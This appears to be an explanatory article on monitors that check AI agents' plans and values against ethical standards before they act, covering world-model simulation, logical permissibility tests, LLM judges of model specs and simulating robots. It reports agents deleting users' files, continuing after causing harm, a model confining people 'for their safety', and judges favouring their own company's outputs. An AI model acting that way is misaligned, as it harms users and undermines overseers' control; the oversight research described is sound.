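# Checking an AI agent's simulated plans and values against an ethical standard before it acts

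## What a monitor checks before an agent acts

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Examples include a warehouse robot, a program that learned a game by trial and error, and a language model with access to a command line, a mailbox or a database. Many agents plan, meaning they put together a sequence of actions before carrying any of them out. A plan has no effects until the agent starts on it, so people or another program can review it and stop it before then.

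A pre-execution monitor checks an agent's plan or values before the agent acts. It works out where the plan would lead, or reads how much the agent values the possible outcomes, and compares the result with a target standard, meaning the ethical rules, judgements or values that people have chosen for the agent. If the plan or values depart from the standard by more than those people allow, the monitor flags the departure.

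An agent that looks after an office's computers might have to free space on a full server, with three plans to choose from.

| Plan | Agent's value | Value under the target standard |
|---|---|---|
| A: delete the audit logs | 10 | 0 |
| B: compress the logs and archive them | 8 | 9 |
| C: ask the administrator and wait | 3 | 6 |

Audit logs record who did what on a system, and someone investigating a break-in may need them long afterwards. The numbers are only illustrative. The agent's order of preference runs A, B, C, as one might expect if it cares about disk space and speed and little else. Under the standard the order is B, C, A. Both orderings put archiving ahead of asking. They part over deletion, which comes first for the agent and last under the standard, so a monitor that only ever watched the agent choose between archiving and asking would see the right choice every time. (Turning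 the disagreement into a single distance is a further step.)

Some real cases are more serious than this example. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing the files on a user's machine. In one, the agent deleted files the user had asked it to archive.

### Rewards, values and world models

The vocabulary for an agent's values comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving a numerical score. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out the standard form. At each step t the agent finds itself in a state s and picks an action a by means of its policy, a rule that leads from states to actions. A reward function gives that step a number, rₜ. What the agent tries to accumulate is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come:

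Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. The state value V(s) is the return the agent can expect on average if it starts in state s and follows its policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the return it can expect on average if it starts in s, takes action a, and then follows its policy. *Topological Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes V as a weighted average of the Q-values of the actions open to the agent, with weights given by the policy.

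If we treat each plan for the full server as a single action that finishes the job, the figures 10, 8 and 3 are Q-values. An agent that always picks the plan with the highest Q-value deletes the logs, so the state "server full" has a value of 10. If the agent picked among the three plans at random, the value would be 7.

An agent can assign a high value to an action that its reward function penalizes, so inspecting only the reward or only the value can mislead. Suppose the office's engineers did write a penalty of 50 for lost logs into the reward function, applied on the day an auditor asks for them. If that day is 200 steps away and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the penalty lowers today's value of deleting the logs by only about 6.7. If deleting them brings a larger immediate gain, the agent will still prefer to delete them, even though the reward function seems responsible.

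A language model with tools usually has no table of Q-values for an engineer to inspect. The engineer has to infer the model's values from its choices or its internal activations, and how far to trust those inferences is a large, separate question.

Predicting what a plan will do also requires a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) uses the term for any representation, inside or outside the agent, that lets a system track where it is, test whether an action is possible and estimate what would follow. The number of steps ahead that the model predicts is its horizon. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a model-free agent learns the best action for each state directly from experience, while a model-based agent also learns a local model of how the environment behaves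 and uses it to plan. A model-free agent therefore provides no forecast, so the monitor needs its own world model. If the agent does have a model, using it is easier, but the monitor then inherits any errors in it.

### Two things called simulation

People use the word "simulation" for two practices that answer different questions.

One kind of simulation runs a plan forward in a world model without taking any real action. In *MCP-Cosmos* (2026), a language-model planner writes a tool call, a world model supplies an imagined reply, and the planner revises its plan in response. No real tool runs until the planner has settled on a sequence of calls. This kind of simulation covers one plan in one situation, such as what would happen to a particular server today if the agent deleted a certain folder.

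The other practice is to have the agent actually carry out its actions, but in an artificial environment. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes such an environment as a faithful replica in which an agent can fail and recover without irreversible harm. For the office agent, engineers would copy the full server, fill the copy with dummy logs, run the agent a few hundred times and count the deletions. This would give them a deletion rate and some idea of the agent's habits, but it would not settle whether the plan now waiting on the real server is acceptable.

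A test result is less reliable when the test environment leaves out details that matter in real use. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) gives the hypothetical case of a robot policy that passes a large simulated test suite and then makes unsafe contact on the real machine, because the simulation had an idealised gripper and a perfectly regular clock. For software agents, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) orders test environments by realism, from recorded logs up to live websites, and finds that the more realistic ones consistently report higher rates of unsafe behaviour for similar risks. A good result in a less realistic environment is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe. Such environments can also flag safe behaviour as unsafe, and the same paper cites a false positive rate of 31.2% for tests in which a language model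 imitates the tools' replies.

A monitor that checks plans before the agent acts depends on forward simulation. Engineers use test environments to find out whether the monitor works well.

### From proposal to flag

After the agent proposes something, the monitor predicts the consequences or reads the agent's values. The monitor then compares the result with the standard and either lets the proposal pass or flags it.

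*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) is a working version for agents that operate a desktop or browser. Before each action, a language model acting as a world model receives the screen state, the candidate action, the task, the recent steps, the current plan and a list of safety policies. It describes in ordinary language the action's immediate effects and its later consequences for the task, and names the policies that these would violate. A fixed rule converts the violations into a risk score, and actions that score at or below a threshold may go ahead. If no candidate qualifies, the agent receives an explanation of the predicted risk and must propose another action. In one of the paper's examples, an agent deletes logs, which causes no visible problem at the time but makes it impossible to trace what happened in a later audit.

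*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the same arrangement in more general and demanding terms. Its scheme has a world model, a safety specification that states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. Where *SafePred* relies on a language model's judgement, this verifier should produce a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of a violation. Even a proof is only as reliable as the world model. If the model of the office server omits a nightly job that empties the archive folder, the verifier could prove that Plan B preserves the logs, and the job could still delete them that night. The scheme does require the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, overestimating where necessary. That may be feasible for a robot in a cage, but I would not count on it for a server that forty people use.

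The monitor can also read the agent's values. It compares the 10, 8 and 3 with the 0, 9 and 6, and can raise a flag before the agent has proposed any plan. How to respond to a flag is a separate decision that requires weighing false alarms against missed harm. The flag stops an action only if the check is also a gate that the action must pass through. In the game-playing system of *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), a program called the plan executor tests each step against the world model's prediction, but the agent still has direct access to the game and can bypass the executor.

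### Bad plans and bad values

A harmful plan does not prove that the agent has bad values. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, draw the line at knowledge. They reserve "misalignment" for cases where a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and use "mistake" where it did not know that harm would follow. Their example of a mistake is an agent running a power grid that is unaware that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes an outage. Nothing in the story suggests that the agent wanted anything the operators did not. (Their yardstick is what the developer intended. An ethical standard can be stricter, since a developer might want the audit logs gone.)

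Suppose an agent on the server has values that match the standard exactly, so it rates the loss of audit records at 0. But its world model wrongly lists the log folder as temporary files, so it proposes to delete the folder. Checking the agent's values for outcomes won't reveal the mistake, which is in the world model. A monitor that predicts consequences with a better world model will catch it.

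If the agent in the table lacks permission to delete, it proposes Plan B, the best plan under the standard, and a check of the plan rightly approves it. But the agent still prefers deletion, and only a check of its values could have detected that. The preference will matter if someone later gives the agent permission to delete.

A Q-value is an expectation, so it depends on both the agent's values and its beliefs. An agent that values the audit records but doesn't know the folder contains them would give a high Q-value to "delete this folder", and so would an agent that places no value on the records. To distinguish the two, the monitor has to check how the agent values the outcome ("the audit records no longer exist"), not the action.

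The reports that Zhong and colleagues gathered suggest that simple mistakes are common. The researchers attribute 76 cases to the model pursuing a different goal from the user's, 50 to an overextended scope and 27 to incorrect use of a tool, with some overlap. In one of the tool errors, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and erased the user's home directory, because an unescaped tilde on the command line stands for that directory. The intention was harmless, and so was the plan as described in words, so the harm could have been foreseen only by predicting what the command would do.

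Mistakes and misalignment also need different remedies. For mistakes, Shah and colleagues recommend more capable systems, staged deployment and shields that verify actions. For misalignment, they propose better oversight in training and, if that fails, monitoring and access controls designed as if the system were an untrusted insider. Showing the office agent what the log folder contains will correct it if it was acting out of ignorance, but won't change it if it is misaligned.

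### Why the check comes first

Checking an agent's plans before it acts matters because some errors can't be undone. Zhong and colleagues looked at 207 reports of actual harm or demonstrated attacks. Deletions made up 39% of them, and where the outcome was known, 40% were at least partly unrecoverable. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. The reports cover only cases that somebody thought worth reporting, so the figures are a poor guide to how often agents fail, but they do show what failure tends to look like.

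*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring a state exactly. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the agent or its user must already be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. Deleting the audit logs fails this test unless a backup exists. Sending them to the wrong address fails even with a backup, because restoring a file doesn't erase what a stranger has seen. Classifying an action is harder than the conditions suggest. When one of the two authors reviewed 148 of the ratings in their draft registry of agent tools, with help from an AI, he agreed with 75.

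An early irreversible step also narrows the agent's later options. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that the consequences of such a step include the whole course of action it sets in motion. A smarter agent cannot reduce those consequences once the step is taken. According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), only different tools can, such as tools with an undo function or workflows that put the irreversible steps last.

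That suggests making more actions reversible as an alternative to predicting their effects. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed the damage and undid it themselves, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. For files on one machine, this approach seems better to me because nobody has to foresee the harm. But it can't undo sending an email, making a payment or leaking a password, so those actions have to be checked beforehand.

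### What the check cannot see

A monitor that works before execution evaluates a forecast, but some harm arises only as the agent acts. The forecast may rest on a false assumption that goes undetected until then. *EMPIRIC* (2026) describes a robot that attaches an expected result to each step of its plan and checks afterwards whether that result occurred. If the robot assumes two blocks are glued together but they separate when it lifts one, execution stops. More simulation beforehand would not have revealed the error, because the simulation relied on the same assumption.

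The world can also change between the check and the act. Suppose Plan B passes at noon, but five minutes later another program fills the disk and the compression job stops with the archive half written. Chen and colleagues concede that a change in the environment or an attacker's intervention can trigger a risk at any stage, and that a prediction with a limited horizon cannot reliably cover such risks in advance.

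An action that looks routine can also cause harm. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that builds a software project containing a malicious component. The agent runs an ordinary build command, which triggers a script that reads the user's private key. A monitor will predict a normal build if its world model includes the command but not the contents of the component.

These cases require checks during and after execution, and those checks do not all find the same things either. *InfraBench* (2026), a test of agents that maintain computer infrastructure, reviewed 16,511 recorded commands and kept 27 of them flagged. Separate checks on the state of the machines after the agents had finished found other kinds of failure, such as changes that did not last or unfinished clean-up.

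## Turning an ethical standard into something a monitor can test

A monitor can only test a standard written in a form it can compute. Before a program can check whether the office agent follows the rule "Take care of other people's records", someone has to decide what counts as a record, what counts as care, and what takes priority when the disk is full. Engineers have tried expressing standards as logical formulas, ranked reasons, rules in ordinary language and labels learned from people's judgements. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) found no consensus on which ethical theory suits which domain, or on which technique best implements a given theory.

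### Logical tests on whole plans

The HERA project (short for hybrid ethical reasoning agents) writes ethical principles as logical formulas and represents actions and their consequences as a causal graph. A program then checks whether a formula holds for a proposed action, and it can use the same graph for several ethical theories. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) extends this kind of test from single actions to plans. A utilitarian test of each step alone would forbid a step that makes things temporarily worse, even if the plan needs that step to reach a better outcome.

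Their tests need a planning model, which lists the facts that can hold, the actions with their effects, the events that happen by themselves, a starting state and a goal. They also need a function u that assigns a number to every action and fact, negative for morally bad ones and positive for good ones. The value of a state is the sum of the values of its facts. The verdict on a plan is either "permissible" or "impermissible".

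In the full-server example, suppose that free disk space is worth 5 and a full disk 0, that records are worth 6 if left in place, 4 if archived and −5 if lost, and that the actions themselves are worth 0. Plan A (delete the logs) totals 5 − 5 = 0, Plan B (archive them) totals 5 + 4 = 9, and Plan C (ask the administrator and wait) totals 0 + 6 = 6 because the disk is still full. These totals match the plans' values under the target standard in the earlier table.

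The utilitarian test permits a plan with final state sₙ only if

u(sₙ) ≥ u(s′) for every reachable state s′.

Plan A fails the test because the agent could have reached 9. Plan C, with 6, fails for the same reason. Only the best outcome passes, so a monitor that used this test would flag the agent for asking permission.

For each bad fact in the final state, the do-no-harm test checks whether the agent could have avoided it by leaving out some of the plan's actions. If so, the plan caused the harm and is impermissible. Plan A ends with the records lost. They would have survived without the delete command, so the monitor flags the plan. Plans B and C pass because they end with no bad facts.

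The principle of double effect permits harm as a side effect but not as a means to a goal. In the version that Lindner and colleagues use, no action may be bad in itself, the goal must contain something good and nothing bad, no harm may be a means to the goal, and the final state must have a total value above zero. Plan A fails the last condition because its total value is 0. If the engineers had valued free space at 6, the total would be 1, and the verdict would depend on whether losing the records is a means to freeing the disk.

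To test whether a harm is a means or a side effect, the program removes the harmful effect from the plan's actions, keeps all their other effects, and checks whether the agent still reaches its goal. Suppose the engineers model the delete command as having two separate effects, lost records and free space. In this model, the agent still frees the space when the loss is removed, so the loss counts as a side effect and the monitor approves the deletion of the audit logs. If they instead model the loss of records as what frees the space, which is how disks work, the loss counts as a means and the monitor flags the plan. The principle and the numbers are the same in both models, so the verdict depends on how the engineers describe the command's effects, which a reviewer could easily miss.

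*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) is stricter, requiring the benefits to outweigh the harm by a significant amount. A surplus of 1 would presumably not be enough. The paper justifies choosing this doctrine by pointing to an experiment with many participants, whose choices in moral dilemmas followed it regardless of their background or ethical views.

A verdict derived by formal logic is easy to trace to its reasons. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) describes how a program can extract the fact that decides a case. If a plan involves a lie, for example, the badness of lying can be both sufficient and necessary for the verdict, and a person reviewing the flagged plan can see that.

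Some of these tests can require a lot of computation. Checking that no single action is bad takes time proportional to the length of the plan, but the do-no-harm test may have to consider every subset of the plan's actions, and a 20-step plan has more than a million. Lindner and colleagues prove that this test and the double-effect test are co-NP-complete, and that the utilitarian test, which considers everything the agent could have done instead, is PSPACE-complete. No known method for such problems stays fast in the worst case as they grow. This hardly matters for an office server with three options, but it would for an agent with hundreds of possible commands at each step.

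The tests ignore whatever the modeller left out. They judge only the final state, so a harm that the plan causes and later repairs goes unnoticed unless the modeller adds a fact that stays true forever once the harm has happened. They also treat the effects of actions as certain. Nallur objects that a human has to build HERA's causal graphs and that the agent cannot revise them when circumstances change. Some requirements may not fit into such a form at all. His example is the rule in the laws of war that harm must be proportionate to the military objective, which he thinks no known ethical governor could assess. (The consequence engines in some robots make do with a simple ranking of harms.)

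### Reasons kept apart from goals

Most agents have no separate component for ethics that a monitor could consult. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, a paper from the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, call this the "flattening problem". In an ordinary agent, a single policy π picks each action from the agent's internal state b:

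aₜ = π(bₜ)

The policy π contains the agent's pursuit of its goal, its moral constraints and the trade-off between them. If the office agent deletes the logs, an engineer cannot tell from π whether it ignored the records or weighed them and decided that disk space mattered more. Jahn and colleagues list four consequences. The reasons for a decision are inaccessible. Implicit constraints tend to fail in unfamiliar situations. People affected by the decision have nothing specific to contest, and anyone who wants to verify the agent's ethics has to verify the whole policy.

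GRACE divides the work among three modules. A Moral Module takes in observations and determines which types of action are permissible, such as "protect the patient's data". A Decision-Making Module, which contains the original agent, picks the concrete action that best serves the agent's goal within those limits. A Guard then checks whether the action belongs to a permitted type and blocks it if it doesn't.

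The Moral Module uses defaults, which are rules that apply unless a higher-priority rule overrides them. A default has the form P(X) → φ(X), where P is a fact that counts as a reason and φ is the type of action it favours. For the server, one default might be "if X contains audit records, preserve X" and another "if the user asks for X, do X". If the first ranks higher, deleting the folder would be ruled out even if the user asked for it, however much space it freed.

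Nobody has to write all the defaults in advance. In the paper's main example, a patient tells an AI therapist that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. The system has a default about protecting private data, so it does not disclose his location and does nothing. A Moral Advisor, who may be a person or a committee, responds that the system should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The Moral Module adds reporting such risks as a new default and ranks it above privacy.

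The patient then asks the system not to intervene. The system has a default in favour of following a patient's wishes, but no priority between that and reporting the risk. The Moral Module therefore passes on both options, and the Decision-Making Module chooses. Jahn and colleagues see this as a use for the agent's flexibility, since the agent can estimate how real the risk is. But it also leaves the hardest moral question to the component built to pursue the goal, which is close to the problem GRACE was meant to solve. A more cautious design would call a person when a priority is missing.

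The Guard has a separate difficulty in matching concrete actions to abstract types. If the agent proposes to call a phone number, the Guard must determine whether the call counts as reporting the risk, and it might refuse if the number does not belong to an emergency service. On the server, it would have to recognise every command that fails to "preserve" a log.

GRACE also cannot represent degrees. It only ranks defaults against one another, so it treats a trivial breach of privacy and a serious one alike unless someone writes separate defaults for them. Evidence for the architecture is still limited. Proof-of-concept versions exist for reinforcement learning and for language models, but the researchers have not yet measured how reliable the whole system is or how much it reduces performance.

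### Rules in ordinary language

Writing the standard as text and having a language model interpret it takes much less work. Examples of such standards include SafePred's list of safety policies and the long public documents in which AI companies describe how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The judge model receives the text along with a plan or response and returns a verdict such as "compliant", "non-compliant" or "ambiguous". Ordinary language keeps distinctions between "may", "should" and "must" that a translation into logic tends to lose, but its words don't have fixed meanings.

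Plan B breaks the rule "preserve the audit logs" if the rule is read narrowly, because the original files no longer exist, but complies if it is read broadly, because an investigator can still read the logs. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes another case, in which GPT-4 controlled an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Those laws forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. When a couple wanted to go to the lobby during a virus lockdown, the model shut the doors and kept them inside for their own safety.

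To find out how often interpretation matters, the researchers adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution and had five open-weight models judge whether responses in real user conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of them. These rates won't carry over directly to a monitor, because full agreement among five judges is a strict test and the judges assessed chat responses rather than plans, but actual constitutions do contain rules this vague.

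He and colleagues measure disagreement by entropy,

D = −Σ P(y) log P(y),

where P(y) is the share of judges who give verdict y. A unanimous panel scores 0, and a panel of five that splits three to two scores 0.97 bits. For the five rules with the most disagreement, they told every judge to use the same method of interpretation, for example to read the rule narrowly. Entropy usually fell, although the best method varied from rule to rule. An operator could use the same measure while the monitor runs, and send plans with high entropy to a person.

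Stronger judges with a more detailed text also disagree. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the complete Model Spec and asked whether responses from OpenAI's models complied with it. Any two judges agreed about 70% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.42. The scenarios forced a choice between two legitimate values, so they were harder than most of what a monitor would see, but they resemble the cases where people would most want its help.

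Sometimes the text contradicts itself, and no interpretation helps. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, split the Model Spec into 405 rules, each with a condition under which it applies and a requirement the model must then meet. Two rules of equal authority are inconsistent if both can apply in the same situation and no response satisfies both, even given the surrounding examples and exceptions. A language model searched for such pairs and reported 13, of which the researchers confirmed five by hand.

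In one of the five, a rule forbids the model from changing parts of a text the user didn't ask it to change, while another requires working code to be free of syntax errors. Suppose a user submits code with a syntax error, asks for explanatory comments and wants only code in return. The model breaks the first rule if it fixes the error and the second if it doesn't. A monitor that tested the rules one at a time would flag either answer.

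*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recommends supplementing the principles with human decisions about particular cases from varied contexts and cultures, much as courts rely on precedent. Narrower questions may also help. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a model judge decided only whether a response showed one specified violation from a rubric. It agreed with individual human raters 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), while the raters agreed with one another 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). Zhang and colleagues set a different task, so the gap between 0.71 and 0.42 doesn't measure the benefit of a rubric. Still, "does this plan remove any record that someone outside the team may need?" is a better question for a monitor than "is this plan responsible?"

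The choice of judge also affects the result, since *SpecEval* (2025) found that some models were consistently stricter judges than others. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave their own outputs slightly higher scores when the standard came from their own company, which is a reason not to have an agent's own model decide whether its plans comply.

### Standards learned from people's judgements

Engineers can collect people's judgements of particular cases and train a model to predict them, instead of writing rules. The model takes a description of an act and returns a score or a label such as "wrong". *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the ETHICS benchmark of 2020, which tested whether language models could predict people's responses to moral scenarios, and the Delphi project, which trained a model on 1.75 million judgements. Most of those judgements came from educated crowd workers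 in the United States, so a monitor built on them would apply that group's moral views to everyone.

Two older projects attached moral labels to text games, in which an agent reads a scene and chooses what to do next. Jiminy Cricket, from 2021, covers 25 text adventures. MACHIAVELLI, from 2023, covers 134 games in which the player picks from a list of choices, and a language model labeled harms such as deception. Games resemble a monitor's work more closely than isolated scenarios do, because actions in a game have consequences later in the story.

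Recent models predict majority judgements well. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) selected 500 items from ETHICS and had three people label each one, drawn from a pool of five with a broadly Central European background. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority label on 88% to 89% of items, while the people agreed with one another on 88%. This comparison slightly favours the models, because a majority label varies less than one person's judgement. The models did worst on questions of justice and character, where agreement ranged from 82% to 88%.

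A label omits the reason for a judgement, so the researchers also asked people and models to select the principles that supported each one, such as avoiding harm or keeping promises. On everyday moral questions, the overlap between a person's reasons and a model's was 0.35, on a scale where 1 means identical choices. The overlap between two people was only 0.42, so most of the divergence also occurs between people. People and models differed more clearly in which reasons they chose. In one item, someone claims not to owe a toll because he stole the car. All the people and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, whereas every model called it morally wrong. The models also cited promise-keeping much less often than people did when judging excuses.

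A monitor that only raises flags might still work if it labels a plan correctly for the wrong reason. But if the monitor also explains its flags to the agent, as SafePred does, a wrong reason could lead the agent to fix the wrong problem. For example, the real problem with Plan A is that it breaks a commitment to keep records for the auditors. If the monitor objects that deletion is disrespectful, the agent could send a polite notice and delete the records anyway.

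### When reasonable standards disagree

All these methods assume that someone has chosen whose ethics to encode. In the trolley problem as Lindner and colleagues formalise it, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever, which diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. They assign 5 to the survival of the five and −5 to their deaths, and 1 to the survival of the one and −1 to that person's death. Pulling the lever gives a total of 5 − 1 = 4, and doing nothing gives 1 − 5 = −4.

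| Plan | Utilitarian test | Do-no-harm test |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever | pass | flag |
| Do nothing | flag | pass |

The do-no-harm test flags pulling the lever because the one man would have lived if the bystander had left it alone. Both monitors have the same facts and forecast, and both are working correctly. The two tests also disagree about Plan C, where much less is at stake. The utilitarian test flags asking the administrator, but the do-no-harm test allows it.

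The simplest response is to choose one standard and state which it is. The monitor is then predictable, and people who object know what they are objecting to. A majority label is also a single standard, but it hides how many people object. A plan that 51 out of 100 people find acceptable gets the same label as a plan that everyone accepts.

An alternative is to keep the whole distribution of judgements, whether from real people or from a simulated citizens' assembly, and to flag a plan when, say, more than a third object. That requires a model that can predict how divided people are. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, tested this on 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, with an average of 32 judgements for each. For every dilemma they compared the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable with the share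 of a model's repeated answers that did:

Δ = |P_human(acceptable) − P_model(acceptable)|

The best single models, all from OpenAI, had an average Δ of 0.25, and a panel of several models reached 0.22. The predictions were close when nearly everyone agreed, but Δ rose to about 0.34 for the OpenAI models when people were split almost evenly. In those cases, the OpenAI models often gave just one answer, usually "acceptable".

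For a monitor, erring towards "acceptable" is worse than erring the other way. If half the public objects to a plan and the model is off by 0.34 towards "acceptable", it predicts that only 16% will object. A monitor that blocks plans when the predicted share of objectors exceeds one third would let this one through. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a similar pattern in dilemmas about self-driving cars, where larger models' judgements follow people's overall preferences but exaggerate them until they are almost deterministic. The judgements also vary with the language of the prompt.

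Part of the trouble may be that models draw on few values. In the explanations Russo and colleagues collected, the ten most common values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but 35.2% of people's. When the researchers prompted models with sets of values that people typically raise on the topic, alignment with human judgements improved by 64.3%. But the forum's commenters don't represent the public, so an operator would need judgements from the people the agent's actions affect.

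The operator can also give each theory a weight according to how much confidence it deserves, and add up the results. In the trolley case, pulling the lever is better than doing nothing by 8 points on the utilitarian count. The do-no-harm test returns only a verdict, so someone first has to turn its objection into a penalty, k. If utilitarianism has weight p and do-no-harm has weight 1 − p, the combined standard favours pulling the lever when

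8p > k(1 − p).

With equal weights, the monitor approves pulling the lever if k is below 8 and prefers doing nothing if k is above 8. Neither theory provides a value for k, so the operator has to pick one and should record it alongside the weights, so that anyone reviewing a flag can see how much the flag depended on that choice.

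## Robots that simulate their options before moving

A standard can be much simpler than these if the agent faces only one kind of danger. For *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) built a small wheeled robot whose standard covered only whether anyone was about to fall into a hole. Before each move, the robot used a component the researchers call a consequence engine to simulate its options and compare where each would leave it and the people nearby. In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) believes that this was the first demonstration of an explicitly ethical robot, and says that there are still none in real-world use.

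### How the engine works

The engine runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller. A tracking system locates the robot and everyone near it, and the engine copies those positions into a simulator. The simulator contains models of the surroundings, the robot and the others, plus an exact copy of the robot's controller. The engine simulates each of the robot's possible next actions in turn, along with the expected movements of the others, and records where everyone ends up. An evaluator scores the danger to each party. A final step compares the scores and passes the result to the controller, which picks the action.

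Winfield and colleagues illustrate the scoring with an example in which a person is walking towards a hole and a robot has four possible moves. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision, and 10 means a fall into the hole.

| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
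| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot and the person collide |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

If every move leaves the person equally safe, the logic keeps the moves that are safe for the robot. Otherwise it keeps only the moves that are least dangerous for the person. Here it keeps only "ahead right", so the robot bumps into the person to keep her out of the hole. If she were in no danger, the robot could choose between turning left and standing still. It would have the same choice if she were going to fall into the hole no matter what it did, because all its moves would then be equally dangerous for her.

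Like the utilitarian test that Lindner and colleagues formalised, this rule compares an action with the alternatives, so it can rule out standing still. A monitor that only vetoes harmful proposals could not have produced the rescue, because a controller heading for its own destination would not propose a collision. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, credit the first implemented system of this general kind to Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech. The group's "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons vetoed any use of force that broke a prohibition or left an obligation unmet.

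The physical robot was an e-puck, a simple machine on two wheels, and it had more than four moves to consider. The researchers laid a grid of 6 by 5 points over a one-metre square around the hole and the robot's destination, and treated moving to each point as an action. Computing time set the number. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, the engine started a new cycle every half second, and each simulation looked 10 seconds ahead:

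600 × 0.5 s ÷ 10 s = 30 actions per cycle.

For the version with 30 actions, the researchers replaced the simple rule with a sum of scores. One term favoured points near the destination, and a stronger one favoured points near anyone in danger. The engine also penalised actions that would take the robot into the hole. A bad action gets a low score and loses to a better one, which has the same effect as removing it, as long as the engineers have chosen the weights well.

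### One person in danger, then two

A second e-puck stood in for the person. It could avoid obstacles but could not detect the hole, which existed only as a 60-centimetre square in the software's map of the arena. When the first robot was alone, it went round the hole every time. When the second robot headed for the hole, the first left its route and moved into the second's path. The second robot's obstacle avoidance then turned it away. This worked in every run, though the paper shows the runs as overlaid tracks and does not give the number of runs in either trial.

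The researchers then added a second "person", at the same distance from the hole as the first. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also titled *Towards an Ethical Robot*, reports 33 runs. The robot saved both in 3 runs, one in 16 and neither in 14, although it had time to save at least one. The videos show that it sometimes "dithers", starting towards one, then turning towards the other and reaching neither in time.

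This happened because the engine kept no memory of its last choice. It chose afresh every half second, so when both "people" were in about equal danger, a small change in position could reverse the result. Each decision was correct under the rule at the time, but the sequence of decisions was useless. The successes depended a good deal on chance. The robots never started from exactly the same place and at the same time, so the danger to one "person" often showed up in the simulation first.

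Winfield and colleagues chose not to add a tie-breaking rule because they thought ethicists should write it and because they wanted to test a balanced dilemma. But most of the harm came from the robot switching between choices, and almost any rule would have prevented that if the robot had kept to its choice. A reader of the blog post quoted a passage from Isaac Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn* in which robots settle an exact tie at random and then stick to the result.

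### Fewer options on a humanoid robot

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, applied the idea to the Nao, a humanoid robot about 60 centimetres tall. Their version considers at most five destinations about once a second, rather than covering an area with a grid. Two are fixed places in the arena, one of which the researchers designate as dangerous. The other three are points along the path the robot expects the person to take. The robot discards any destination it could not reach before the person does.

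Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, doubt that the grid would work in most real settings, because there may be no sensible way to divide up the space and there would be too many actions to simulate. Sampling avoids simulating so many actions, but choosing which options to simulate then becomes part of the ethical decision. The three points lie exactly where an interception would take place, so the engineers had already worked out what a rescue looks like. The evaluator could not select shouting a warning, even if that were the best response.

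To score an option, the robot calculates the person's safety from d, her predicted final distance from the dangerous place:

I = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

With d in metres, this gives the person a safety value of 0.08 at the dangerous place itself, 0.5 at 25 centimetres and 0.92 at half a metre. If the value is 0.75 or below, it is the whole score. Above 0.75, or beyond about 36 centimetres, the person counts as safe, and the score depends on the robot's own safety and whether it obeys her orders. This scoring was meant to follow the order of Asimov's three laws, with human safety first, obedience second and self-preservation last.

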